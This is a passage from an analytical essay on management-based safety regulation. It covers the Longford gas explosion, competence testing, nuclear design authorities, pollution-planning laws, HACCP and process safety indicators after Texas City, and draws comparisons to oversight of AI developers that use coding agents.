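A HAZOP would probably have found the hazard. Esso's procedures called for one on each of its major existing plants, and the company had done them for the other two gas plants. It budgeted for a study of Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out, and the Commission could find no satisfactory explanation. The prompts for such a study include "no flow" and "low temperatures", which together nearly describe the accident. The Commission called it "inconceivable" that the study would have missed the factors that contributed to the accident. Investigators from Exxon, Esso's parent company, listed the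 missing study as a contributing factor in their draft report but not in the final version.

Esso's other safeguards had come to depend on the HAZOP study. A 1994 risk assessment left out most process hazards because the HAZOP was due the following year. Gas Plant 1 was due for another assessment in 1997, but this moved to 1999 when Esso changed its schedule from every three years for the riskiest sites to every five years for all sites.

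PSM did not apply in Australia. If it had, Esso would have had to finish its first hazard analysis by May 1997, sixteen months before the explosion. Victoria had no law requiring Esso to submit a safety report identifying the plant's hazards, and the Commission blamed the state government for this (Oil & Gas Journal, 1999).

In 1992 Esso also moved its plant engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. Over the next few years it cut the number of supervisors and gave operators more responsibility for troubleshooting. Clarke, in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, notes that "competency-based training" supported the new roles. Esso didn't assess the risks of either change. It argued that the move made no difference because engineers could see plant data from Melbourne. The Commission disagreed because engineers and operators had picked up vital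 information from each other in informal conversations, which phone calls and site visits didn't replace.

Witnesses told the Commission that Esso's management system was world class. According to Clarke, it ran to about 140 manuals and documents. An external team assessed the system in March and April 1998 and concluded that Esso had applied it successfully. The Commission found the system repetitive, circular and often impenetrable, and decided that the assessors' method must have been flawed.

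A better warning came on 28 August, four weeks before the explosion, when the plant lost its lean oil flow and parts of it became unusually cold, though not cold enough to make the steel brittle. Nobody filed an incident report, because in practice staff rarely reported process upsets that caused no injury or damage. The Commission thought a report would probably have revealed the danger and how to avert it.

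In 2001 a jury convicted Esso on 11 workplace safety charges, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Australian court convicts Esso for Longford gas plant explosion* (2001).

Longford shows that a firm can have a respected system, a good audit and a full set of training records while its staff don't understand a lethal hazard. One accident can't show how many plants sign off their operators in the same way and never explode.

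### Better tests

The Commission recommended requiring Esso to demonstrate its methods for teaching staff about hazards. *Inspection of Competence Management Systems at COMAH Establishments* (2025), a UK regulators' guide to inspecting major-hazard sites, lists Longford among the accidents to which a lack of competence contributed.

In a paper for a project commissioned by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Wright and colleagues found that checks varied widely. Inspectors told them it was common to assume people were competent because they had taken a course or had been in the job for years. The most frequent form of assessment was a supervisor or trainer watching someone work. Three of the onshore companies they surveyed had analysed their tasks to work out which were critical to safety and how staff should do them, but two had no systematic approach.

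They recommend starting from the risk assessment. The firm identifies the tasks that could contribute to a major accident, defines the correct way to do each one, and has a competent, independent assessor watch the person do it. Operators with emergency duties might have to handle three accident scenarios taken from the plant's safety case. A safety engineer might have to find every deliberate defect in a piping diagram, which would be very hard to do by repeating phrases from a manual.

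HSE also advises in its guidance that trainers and assessors need enough experience and understanding of the process to be credible to the workforce. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, warns in its testing guidance that poor tests, or poor interpretation of the results, can significantly affect nuclear safety. At an AI company, the only people qualified to examine an engineer on the training code may be that engineer's colleagues, which makes independent assessment hard.

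These tests are limited by how competence is defined. HSE's *Training and competence* defines it as being able to carry out responsibilities and activities to a recognised standard on a regular basis. Longford's operators could presumably do that on most days. They had run the plant for years, but they did not know why the lean oil mattered, which normal operation never required them to know. A performance test would have exposed this gap only if it had included a loss of lean oil. Somebody would have had to think of that scenario, and there was no hazard study to suggest it.

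### Knowledge that the organisation has to keep

Testing individuals doesn't help much if the people who understood the design have left. Guidance for the nuclear industry addresses this problem because a reactor may run for decades after its designers retire or the company that built it closes.

INSAG-19, a 2003 report by an advisory group to the IAEA, set out the idea of a "design authority", a formally designated group within the company that operates the reactor. This group keeps the knowledge of the design, including the reasons behind it, and decides whether a proposed change is compatible with the rest of the plant. The group can rely on the original manufacturer for detailed knowledge of particular parts, but it remains responsible for the design as a whole.

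The UK's nuclear regulator applies a related idea to the use of contractors. A company licensed to run a nuclear site may pay others to do much of the work, but it must remain an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to specify the work, supervise it and judge whether to accept the result.

PSM is less demanding here. A chemical firm must look into a contractor's safety performance before hiring it and tell the contractor about the plant's hazards. It doesn't have to show that its own staff could judge the technical quality of the work.

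An AI developer that hands work to agents is in a similar position to a nuclear licensee that hands work to contractors. The developer could appoint a group as the design authority for each important component, such as the software that selects training data. The group would approve changes, record the reasons for them and be able to explain both. To be an intelligent customer, the developer would need staff who can tell when the agents have solved the wrong problem. This requires more of people than the "leads" level of AI involvement does.

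The comparison is imperfect because a contractor that designs a pump usually has someone who understands it and can answer the licensee's questions, while there may be no such person for a component written by agents. The developer can ask an agent to explain the code at any hour and for little money, and a licensee can't expect that kind of access to a retired engineer. But the agent's explanation may be fluent and wrong, and only someone who already understands the component can reliably spot the error.

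Independent checking is also harder. A licensee can hire a second firm to review the first firm's calculations. At Anthropic, Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, so it may miss the same problems it missed when writing the code. Using another company's model might reduce this problem, but it still wouldn't give any person an understanding of the work.

Speed is another difference. A nuclear licensee can delay a modification for months until its engineers are satisfied. An AI developer that did this for every change would lose most of the benefit of using agents. The nuclear approach therefore looks practical only for a small number of critical components, and someone would have to decide which ones.

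A design authority can explain why a reactor is designed as it is because people chose its parts using well-understood physics. An AI design authority could explain the training code in this way, but not the trained model's behaviour.

### Which of these rules test understanding?

Very few of the legal duties do, and the better tests are mostly in guidance.

| Requirement | What the firm has to show | Does it test understanding? |
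|---|---|---|
| PSM process safety information | Written facts about the chemicals, process and equipment | No, but it gives staff something to learn from |
| PSM hazard analysis | The team's findings and what the firm did about them | Indirectly, because the team has to work out what could go wrong |
| PSM management of change | The technical basis for a change and its effect on safety | Indirectly, because someone has to explain the change |
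| PSM and EPA Program 3 training record | Who had the training, when, and how the firm checked that they understood it | Yes, but the firm sets the standard |
| EPA Program 2 training | Operators "trained or tested competent" | Only if the firm chooses to test |
| HACCP training | A completed course | Not understanding of the plant itself |
| Assessment advised by Wright and colleagues | Performance in realistic scenarios or on planted defects | Yes, for hazards the firm has identified |
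| Nuclear design authority and intelligent customer | People able to judge the design and the contractors' work | Only if the regulator questions those people |

Esso could easily have filled in PSM's training record. It had the names and dates, and it could have described its method of checking as "verbal assessment with coaching". An inspector could have objected that PSM requires the employer to "ascertain" that operators understood, as well as keep a record, and that asking operators whether they understood does not establish that they did. But the inspector would have had to question the operators to learn that Esso checked this way, as the Commission did after the explosion.

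## Have management-based rules reduced harm?

Planning rules probably reduced toxic pollution from US factories in the 1990s. Some states required factories to plan and others didn't, so researchers could compare the two groups. The evidence on food safety and chemical accidents is weaker because most of it compares figures from before and after a rule, and other things changed in between.

### Fourteen states that required plans

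The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals grew out of a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on contamination. By the late 1980s a campaign group looked strong enough to win a ban on a wide range of chemicals, so industry negotiated with it. The legislature unanimously passed the resulting compromise, which required firms to plan and to report on their planning to the state, but left them free to ignore the finished plan (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*).

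In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether the management-based laws that fourteen states adopted in the 1990s worked. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which large plants report their annual releases of listed chemicals.

She compared the change in releases at plants in planning states with the change at similar plants elsewhere. Suppose plants in a planning state cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 60, while similar plants elsewhere went from 100 to 70. The better estimate of the law's effect is 10 tonnes rather than 40, because the other plants cut 30 tonnes without it.

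The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. States that pass environmental laws tend to have voters who care about pollution, and their factories might have cleaned up anyway. Stavins and Miller write in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the government grant that funded the study, that it therefore controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, the characteristics of plants and firms, and unrelated changes over time. Such controls are never perfect. In Massachusetts, for instance, firms had just escaped a ban, and some may have cut back because they feared another attempt.

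Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced their total toxic releases by more than other plants did, even though the laws didn't require them to emit less. These plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste in the first place. According to Stavins and Miller, regulated plants reduced releases "by 30% more" than unregulated ones. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe an earlier presentation of the research, in which the difference was nearly 60,000 pounds per plant.

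It also fits the theory that some firms will act on a plan once they have paid for it. But the laws also required plants to file public progress reports, and four states made them disclose each year how much of each chemical they used. Stavins and Miller argue that the progress reports made it easier to compare plants in the same industry. Some of the effect may therefore come from publicity, and a rule that let firms keep their plans confidential might achieve less.

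### Did pollution fall as much as the reports suggest?

The main weakness of Bennear's study is that plants reported their own releases. The data can mislead even if firms are honest, because a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. If its use drops just below the threshold, its reported releases of that chemical fall to zero, even if it still releases some.

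Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and stops reporting the second because the plant's use of it has fallen below the reporting threshold. The plant's reported releases have fallen from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if it still releases as much of the second chemical as before, the true total is 995.

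Their project estimated how often this happened in Massachusetts. State forms asked plants why they had stopped reporting a chemical, and about a third answered. The researchers used those answers and each plant's closeness to the threshold to predict the other plants' reasons. They concluded that up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts releases might come from chemicals that plants had stopped reporting. Ignoring the thresholds could also put a plant in the wrong quarter of the pollution rankings 45% of the time.

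The 40% is an upper bound, which assumes that plants kept releasing the missing chemicals at the old rate indefinitely. It also applies to the total decline in one state, so it should not be subtracted from Bennear's estimate. Plants in other states faced reporting thresholds too, and if they dropped chemicals from their reports at the same rate, much of the error would cancel out. But a planning law may give plants an extra reason to get below the threshold, and the error would then make the law look more effective than it was. Using less of a toxic chemical to get below the threshold is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the register would show.

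### Help and penalties

Linda Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, studied a broader group of state pollution programmes in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (2011). Some of the programmes offered factories free technical advice, training or grants. Others charged fees for filing reports on toxic releases, or fined plants that failed to report. Bui followed 7,157 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003.

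Average releases were about 40% lower after a state adopted a programme than before. After accounting for the year, the industry and fixed differences between plants, Bui estimated that the programmes cut releases by only 11.5% to 12.4%. The two figures cover slightly different sets of plants, because her main analysis left out states with numerical reduction targets. Still, the simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programmes look over three times as effective as she estimated.

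The effect was about 24% in states that acted before 1990 and about 5% in states that acted later, though the second figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This doesn't fully agree with Bennear, who found an effect from laws passed in the 1990s. Bui's explanation is that factories in the later states had already learned from the earlier ones. She also gave the later states a false adoption date of 1987 to check whether her method would find an effect where there was none, and it did not. She acknowledges that this may seem unsurprising, since the real dates showed no clear effect in those states either, but argues that it is still reassuring because the real and false dates gave very different estimates.

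*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), a later version of the research, estimated that state programmes cut releases by 11% to 15%. It also found strong evidence that knowledge spread between states, mostly within industries rather than between neighbours. If ideas from the planning states also reached Bennear's comparison plants, those plants would have become cleaner too, and her study would understate the laws' effect.

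Bui didn't test the planning requirement separately, so her work can't confirm Bennear's result. It also raises the possibility that some of the benefit came from free technical assistance, if states that required planning offered more of it. But the estimated effect of that assistance depended on which chemicals she counted. In the early states, it appeared to increase releases when she included every chemical and to reduce them when she left out those covered by the Clean Air Act. The second result is more credible because that Act imposed its own requirements on plants during the same years.

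Bui's findings on reporting are the most useful for designing a process indicator. Filing fees were followed by higher reported releases, and Bui suspects that plants were changing their reports, not their pollution. A plant that expects closer scrutiny may overstate its releases because it is unlikely to be punished for doing so. Penalties for not reporting worked only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. For other chemicals, neither regulators nor Bui could tell an honest report from a careless one.

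### HACCP's results

For HACCP, by contrast, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) tested meat for Salmonella itself, so the figures don't depend on what plants chose to report. *Management-Based Regulation* records that after HACCP began, the share of poultry, beef, pork and turkey samples with Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. But the rule applied nationwide, so there were no exempt plants to compare with.

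If Bui's 40% could shrink to about 12% after a proper comparison, HACCP's 10% to 60% might shrink as well. Coglianese and Lazer call such data "at best a limited estimate" because the data don't control for other causes. An obvious one is the Salmonella standards that USDA applied to meat in the same period. Plant managers might have cleaned up because they feared failing a test, without learning much from their hazard analysis.

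The combined incidence of seven major foodborne bacterial infections also fell, by 23% between 1996 and 2001, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The rule's ultimate purpose is to prevent illness, but this decline is even harder to attribute to it, because the period starts before HACCP took effect and people also catch these infections from foods that HACCP didn't cover.

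Meanwhile, many plants weren't complying. In 2000 and 2001 USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly under 1% of those it inspected, and found significant HACCP violations in 44. In 42 of these the hazard analysis was incomplete. The rest of the plan depends on this analysis, because a plant can't set a limit for a hazard it hasn't listed. If the department chose plants it already had doubts about, the national rate may have been lower, but the problem was probably not rare.

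The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that most fish processors still didn't have compliant plans three years after the seafood HACCP rule took effect. Sanitary practices had improved, but the FDA hadn't tracked bacteria in seafood, so nobody could tell whether the fish was safer.

Three things could explain why contamination fell even though so many plants had inadequate plans. An incomplete analysis might still cover Salmonella and omit something less common. Taking temperatures and cleaning equipment might prevent most contamination, however badly the plant has written up its reasoning. Or the Salmonella standards might have caused the decline. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, and the answer matters for other management-based rules. If the first or second is right, a regulator can tolerate mediocre plans. If the third is right, a regulator that copied the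 planning duty without the outcome standard would leave out what reduced contamination.

### Supreme Beef

In 2001 a federal appeals court held in *Supreme Beef Processors v. US Department of Agriculture* that the department had exceeded its legal authority in setting the Salmonella standards. The court reasoned that the standards measured, at least in part, contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant.

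Suppose two equally clean plants grind raw beef with the same equipment, and neither has a step, such as cooking, that would kill bacteria. The first buys from a slaughterhouse where 4% of the meat carries Salmonella, and the second from one where 12% does. The second plant's ground beef will test positive for Salmonella more often even if its staff do everything right. To find out what each plant contributed, the regulator would have to test the meat both when it arrives and when it leaves.

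The test still had some value as a measure of management, because a plant can choose its suppliers and HACCP requires it to reassess its plan if a change of supplier could affect the hazards. The risk to someone eating the mince is also the same wherever the Salmonella came from. Coglianese and Lazer describe the legal arguments as unrelated to HACCP, and the court was deciding what the department had the power to do, not whether outcome tests are useful.

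A regulator that judges firms by results has to know which results they control. This would be hard to determine when a company adapts another developer's AI model and inherits some of its faults. A behavioural test could show that the product was unsafe but might not show which company's work had made it unsafe.

### Can inspectors judge a plan?

When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, FDA inspectors visited fish processors only once a year. They usually checked the plan, records and actual process for a single product line. In about half of these inspections, the line wasn't running, so they could review only the paperwork. Inspectors learned nothing about the plant's other products, and little about how staff handled problems unless one occurred during the visit.

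For everything else, the inspector relied on the plant's own records. One critic of HACCP warned that firms have little reason not to falsify these records unless the law protects whistleblowers. There is no estimate of how often this happens, but Bui's results suggest that the worry is reasonable, since penalties seemed to affect reporting only where officials had another way to check.

USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but they lacked the expertise to assess a plan's design, and a full review could take up to five more years in two large offices. During such a delay, a plant must either keep an old plan that no longer fits its operations or work for years under a new one that no expert has reviewed. AI agents can rewrite a developer's software many times in far less than five years.

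The department also had trouble tracking repeat offenders, partly because it had no uniform criteria for what counted as a repeat. An inspector enforcing a technology-based rule can easily count how often a plant has used the wrong oven, but each HACCP violation relates to the plant's own plan. Without an agreed way to classify violations, inspectors can't tell from a database whether a missed temperature check in March and an unlisted hazard in June stem from the same poor management or are unrelated.

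Approving plans in advance might help. Canada did this for fish processors, while the US checked plans only after firms had begun to use them. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference largely to the Canadian regulator's better funding. They think early involvement is most useful where the criteria for a good plan are unclear or firms might treat planning as mere paperwork. Both conditions seem likely to apply to plans for human understanding of AI systems. But regulators still need to inspect firms later, so approving plans adds to their work.

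Regulators can also get expertise from private auditors, who may know an industry better than officials do and can spread the cost of learning about it across many clients. If audits are voluntary, the regulator may also be able to use firms' refusals to decide where to look first. The usual problem is that the firm chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a reason to be a little more lenient than a government inspector. The regulator must then judge both the firm and the auditor. At Longford, the external team that praised Esso's management system finished its work months before the explosion.

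The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) experimented with using insurers' loss-prevention engineers to check plans for chemical accidents. This looks like a better arrangement, because an insurer that overlooks a serious hazard may have to pay for the accident.

### Does it matter whether managers care?

Firms with good plans might be safer because of the plans, or because the kind of manager who writes a good plan also runs a safe plant. Coglianese and Nash discuss this problem in their account of a research conference at Harvard University, where the political scientist Robert Kagan reported on pulp and paper mills in four countries. Kagan divided the mills' managers into five types, from "true believers" to "environmental laggards". He found that firms with committed managers generally polluted less. One participant suggested that a formal management system might be just a by-product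 of whatever had already made a firm want to improve.

Bennear's study is the best evidence against the argument that, if commitment is what counts, a law requiring plans from everyone will mostly produce paperwork. The planning laws she studied applied to reluctant plants as well as keen ones, so she wasn't comparing volunteers with everyone else. Plants still improved on average, though some may have made large gains and others none.

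Voluntary schemes are much harder to evaluate. EPA and the metal-finishing industry launched one in 1998, and more than 300 firms joined. The firms could show environmental improvements since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston of the University of Pennsylvania found that many of these came before the scheme began, and he judged the scheme's effect to be limited at best.

Another study at the conference surveyed 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those factories reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories with no system. The two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. The managers were assessing their own factories, and those who had installed a system may have been inclined to think it worked.

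Many participants thought that the largest environmental gains require heavy capital spending or a change of business strategy, and doubted that planning requirements alone could lead to either. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. Their conclusion seems fair, given that the evidence ranges from clear improvement to no improvement.

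Bui also found that some programmes became less effective over time. She suggests that factories may have responded at first because they expected stricter regulation, then made less effort when it didn't come. If so, a planning rule works partly because firms believe the regulator could impose something stricter.

### Disasters too rare to count

Evidence on chemical accidents is even more limited. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the US rules improved safety practices, and support for the rules from both industry and unions. They also cite a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997. But the process safety management standard dates from 1992 and EPA's parallel rule from 1996, so neither existed for the first half of that period.

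Better statistics would only partly solve the problem. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that safety rules are inherently difficult to assess when they are meant to prevent catastrophes that are already rare. Suppose an industry averages one catastrophe a year, each independent of the others, and the government introduces a planning rule that has no effect. There is still about a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer catastrophes over the next five years, which would make it look as if the rule had at least halved the risk. If the rule did halve the risk, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of five or more catastrophes over the same period, and the rule would look useless.

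Researchers can instead study smaller accidents, which provide far more data. Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania analysed nearly 2,000 of them at more than 15,000 chemical facilities, and found that economic conditions, regulation and community pressure all influenced how often they happened. But the causes of small accidents may differ from those of large ones, and a single pump failure could still cause an explosion at a plant with few injuries.

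The effect of a planning rule is also hard to isolate when other rules apply at the same time. Rules that require management systems usually come with narrower ones aimed at specific hazards, according to the National Academies, and regulators who rely on management systems must consider whether they can audit and inspect them. Management systems also take time and money. One participant at the Harvard conference guessed that the paperwork for EPA's chemical accident rule took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. That expense would be small if the rule prevented another disaster like Bhopal, but nobody can observe the accidents a rule prevents.

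As Stavins and Miller explain, the theoretical model that accompanied Bennear's study supports using planning rules where risk reduction is hard to measure, planning effort is easy to measure, and more planning reliably reduces risk. But the evidence that such rules work comes mainly from pollution, where researchers could at least count the pounds released and a plant could save money by wasting fewer chemicals. Preventing an explosion saves far more money, although that saving never appears in the accounts.

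An AI regulator couldn't wait for the accident record to show whether its rule was working either. It would need other evidence that the required activity made the models safer. For a rule on human understanding, that means evidence that developers whose staff can explain their systems catch dangerous flaws more often than developers whose staff can't.

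## What makes a process indicator sound?

A sound process indicator gets worse when a particular danger grows, early enough for someone to act. BP's main safety figure at its Texas City refinery instead improved in the years before the 2005 explosion there.

### What BP was counting at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a tower at the refinery overfilled with flammable liquid while its unit was starting up. Pressure-relief devices opened and sent the hot liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum couldn't hold it all, so some escaped and caught fire. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

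At CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, vehicle accidents and other events that hurt one person at a time. BP's injury rates had improved, and the company took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

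Figures in Hopkins's *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) show how misleading this was. The site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 it improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus. Three people had died at the site that year, two of them in process-related accidents, but the official injury rate excludes deaths. The number of times material escaped from the equipment meant to contain it rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

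So BP already had a better indicator, but it didn't matter to managers. Cost-cutting determined half of most workers' bonuses. Safety determined a tenth, and BP measured it by injuries. The performance contracts of the site's senior managers contained no measure of process safety. Hopkins points out that nobody in the airline industry would judge flight safety by how many employees miss work through injury. Esso's plant at Longford also had an impeccable injury rate.

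The Baker Panel found two other problems with the information that reached BP's executives. Audits concentrated on whether the required management systems existed, and BP didn't seem to use the audits to check whether those systems worked. BP also combined figures from different refineries, so the figures that reached the head of the refining business didn't show how any one refinery was doing. Even a good indicator is of little use if combining the figures hides a bad result from the people who could act on it.

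The panel recommended that BP adopt an integrated set of leading indicators, which can give warning before harm occurs, and lagging indicators, which record failures afterwards.

### Two indicators for each control

The UK regulator, HSE, had already published a method for choosing process indicators. Its 2006 guide *Developing process safety indicators*, written with the Chemical Industries Association, recommends one leading and one lagging indicator for each important safety control, an arrangement it calls "dual assurance".

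A firm starts with what could go wrong, such as a storage tank bursting. It lists the possible causes, including wear, corrosion and excess pressure, and the control that should prevent each one, such as inspection and maintenance for wear. The firm then defines success, which here means that no safety-critical equipment fails because a part has worn out. The lagging indicator is the number of such failures, including those that cause no leak or injury.

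To find a leading indicator, the firm asks which parts of the control have to work every time and which tend to deteriorate. For maintenance, it might track the percentage of safety-critical equipment that staff inspect on schedule.

Each leading indicator needs a tolerance, which is the point at which senior managers must hear about a problem. A firm might tolerate no overdue inspections, or a few. HSE says the management team should set this figure, not the person responsible for the activity. Otherwise the head of maintenance could decide how far behind the inspections must fall before anyone else finds out. The firm must then follow up every breach, because the information is of little use if nobody acts on it.

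The pair is also useful when the two indicators disagree. If inspections are badly behind schedule but nothing fails, HSE thinks the leading indicator is probably too far removed from whatever is keeping the plant safe. For example, a firm might be counting how many staff have finished their induction training when safety depends on whether they are competent at one particular task. If inspections are on schedule but equipment keeps wearing out, the control itself probably doesn't work.

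US meat plants showed the first pattern when contamination fell even though almost all the plants reviewed in depth had serious faults in their HACCP plans. Longford showed the second, where operators had been signed off and the audit had been successful.

But HSE's interpretation of the first pattern could be dangerous if failures are rare. A plant with late inspections and no failures may have chosen a poor leading indicator, or it may have been lucky so far. If it was lucky, the indicator is providing the early warning the firm wanted, and the firm would be wrong to replace it. HSE itself says that chance often decides whether a system failure is minor or catastrophic. The comparison therefore works only if the lagging indicator counts something that happens fairly often.

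HSE also advises firms to choose only a few indicators, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. Firms should review the set every few years, since a new process or the loss of experienced staff can make an old indicator meaningless.

### The oil industry's four tiers

After Texas City, CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, to develop a standard set of indicators with the United Steelworkers union. API published Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754) in 2010. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, listed in its second edition, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016). A presentation by Keim of API arranges the tiers as a pyramid, with the most serious events at the top.

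| Tier | What it covers | Who defines it | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material with greater consequences | The standard | The public |
| 2 | Escapes of material with lesser consequences | The standard | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The company | The company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of the management system | The company | The company |

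A Tier 3 event might be a relief valve opening because the pressure got too high. A Tier 4 indicator might be the share of inspections or training that is overdue.

People outside the company can compare refineries on Tiers 1 and 2 because every company uses the same definitions, but these tiers record releases that have already happened. Tiers 3 and 4 can give an earlier warning, but each company defines its own indicators and keeps the figures private. For European chemical sites, JRC's *Safety Performance Indicators*, a document from the European Commission's research centre, similarly treats the indicators as the operator's own. It says government agencies generally shouldn't define them, although an operator may agree on a set to share with inspectors. This makes sense to the extent that the best early indicators depend on the plant, but it means a regulator that wants early warnings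 has to look at figures it can't easily compare.

Standard definitions also need updating. API (2026) announced a fourth edition in August, which adjusts the cost thresholds for Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to account for inflation. Without this adjustment, rising prices could push the cost of the same fire damage over a threshold, and a company's record would get worse even though its plants were no more dangerous.

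Who chooses the indicators also matters. CSB had wanted labour, government, environmental groups and scientists to help write the standard. According to Keim, the three unions on the committee withdrew in August 2009, before the first edition came out. In 2022, fifteen years after its original recommendation, CSB accepted the third edition as an adequate response but regretted that the drafting committee lacked community leaders, regulators and environmental groups. API had invited a wide range of people to take part, but the industry still had most of the say over the figures the public would use to judge it.

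### Does it matter which indicators are "leading"?

Hopkins thought the distinction between leading and lagging indicators mattered very little. A firm that runs a refinery could measure the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on time, the share of alarms that fail those tests, or the number of alarms that fail in use. The first measures activity, and the other two measure whether the alarms work.

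Hopkins showed that the HSE guide classifies failed alarm tests inconsistently. Under its formal definition, they are a leading indicator, because staff discover the fault during a routine check. Elsewhere the guide treats lagging indicators as measures of outcomes, which would make a failed test lagging, because the alarm was already broken when staff tested it. The formal definition doesn't cover on-time testing, though the guide's examples of leading indicators include measures of that kind.

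He found a related confusion in the Baker Panel's report, in which the panel blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators. The injury rate was a poor indicator because it measured the wrong hazard, not because it lagged. The indicator that the panel considered most important for BP was itself lagging, a combined count of fires, explosions, escapes of material and process-related injuries.

The difference between activity and results seems more useful. One refinery could test every alarm on time and find that a third don't work, while another could fall behind on its tests even though all its alarms work. Anyone who looked only at the testing schedule would misjudge both refineries.

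Hopkins would count failures in use wherever there are enough of them to give a meaningful rate, because they are the closest to an accident. Otherwise, Hopkins would move away from the accident "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences". Whether there are enough failures depends on how many sites we look at. A whole industry may have enough deaths each year to show a trend, while a single site can go for years without one, so a death there doesn't show that safety has got worse. The site has to count something more common, such as injuries if the concern is personal safety, or escapes of material if the concern is explosions.

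One of his examples is Chinese coal mining, which by his figure was killing well over 10,000 people a year. If the mines carried out more safety audits in response and the death rate stayed the same, he says, we would have to conclude that safety had not improved. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* also argues that people undervalue lagging indicators. A near miss means that a control has already failed, and the firm can learn from it as it would from an accident, though people often treat it as a lucky escape.

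### How many cases would it take?

Health care shows how quickly it becomes impractical to count rare harm. Suppose that an operation seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, and a hospital wants to know whether the rate has doubled to 2 in 1,000. The hospital also tracks a safety step, such as giving an antibiotic before surgery. Staff do this for 80% of patients, and the hospital wants to know whether the figure has fallen to 70%. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.)

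A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients the hospital needs in each group, one from before the change and one from after:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real (the test's "power").

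For the rise in harm:

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

For the fall in compliance:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

A hospital that performs 2,000 of these operations a year would need almost 12 years of records on each side of the change to detect the doubling of harm, but less than two months on each side to detect the fall in compliance.

But these two changes aren't equivalent. Even if the antibiotic prevented this harm completely, so that every case occurred among the patients who missed it, an increase in the share of patients missing it from 20% to 30% would raise the harm by only half, from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000. The hospital would need about 78,000 patients in each group to detect that. The fair comparison is therefore 290 patients against 78,000, which favours the process indicator even more.

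But this assumes that the antibiotic works. If it did nothing, the hospital would notice the fall in compliance just as quickly, and patients would be no worse off. The calculation shows how soon a hospital could detect a change in what its staff do, but finding out whether the change matters to patients requires separate medical evidence.

Another advantage of process indicators is that they depend less on factors outside an organization's control. A hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is excellent, just as a meat plant may fail a Salmonella test because of its supplier. The share of suitable patients who got their antibiotic depends much more on the hospital's own staff.

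The statistical argument is weaker for AI behaviour that tests can reveal, because a developer can run 23,500 test prompts far more easily than a hospital can treat 23,500 patients.

### Do process indicators predict accidents?

Trade publications sometimes claim with great confidence that process indicators predict incidents. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), promises that a well-designed programme "will serve as your crystal ball".

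Researchers have been much more cautious. Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues (2016), in *Process safety indicators, a review of literature*, concluded that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet". They reported doubts in the original research about both dividing indicators into leading and lagging and reducing safety to numbers. They also found an ambiguous relationship between indicators of management and organisation and the hidden weaknesses that accident investigators keep finding. This last finding is the most relevant to measuring human understanding, since such a measure would be an indicator of management and organisation.

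Three years later, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, still found little published empirical research on these indicators, although people had written a great deal about them. They argued that if leading indicators really come before lagging ones, the two should be logically connected, and that nobody had demonstrated such a connection. They doubted whether a count of safety meetings, for instance, gives any information about how major accidents happen.

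Other reviews agree. JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* describes a literature review for Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, which found "no proof and agreement about valid, effective, and reliable indicators". Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers recommends leading indicators because they let a firm deal with problems as they develop, but warns that they are "also not predictive of the future".

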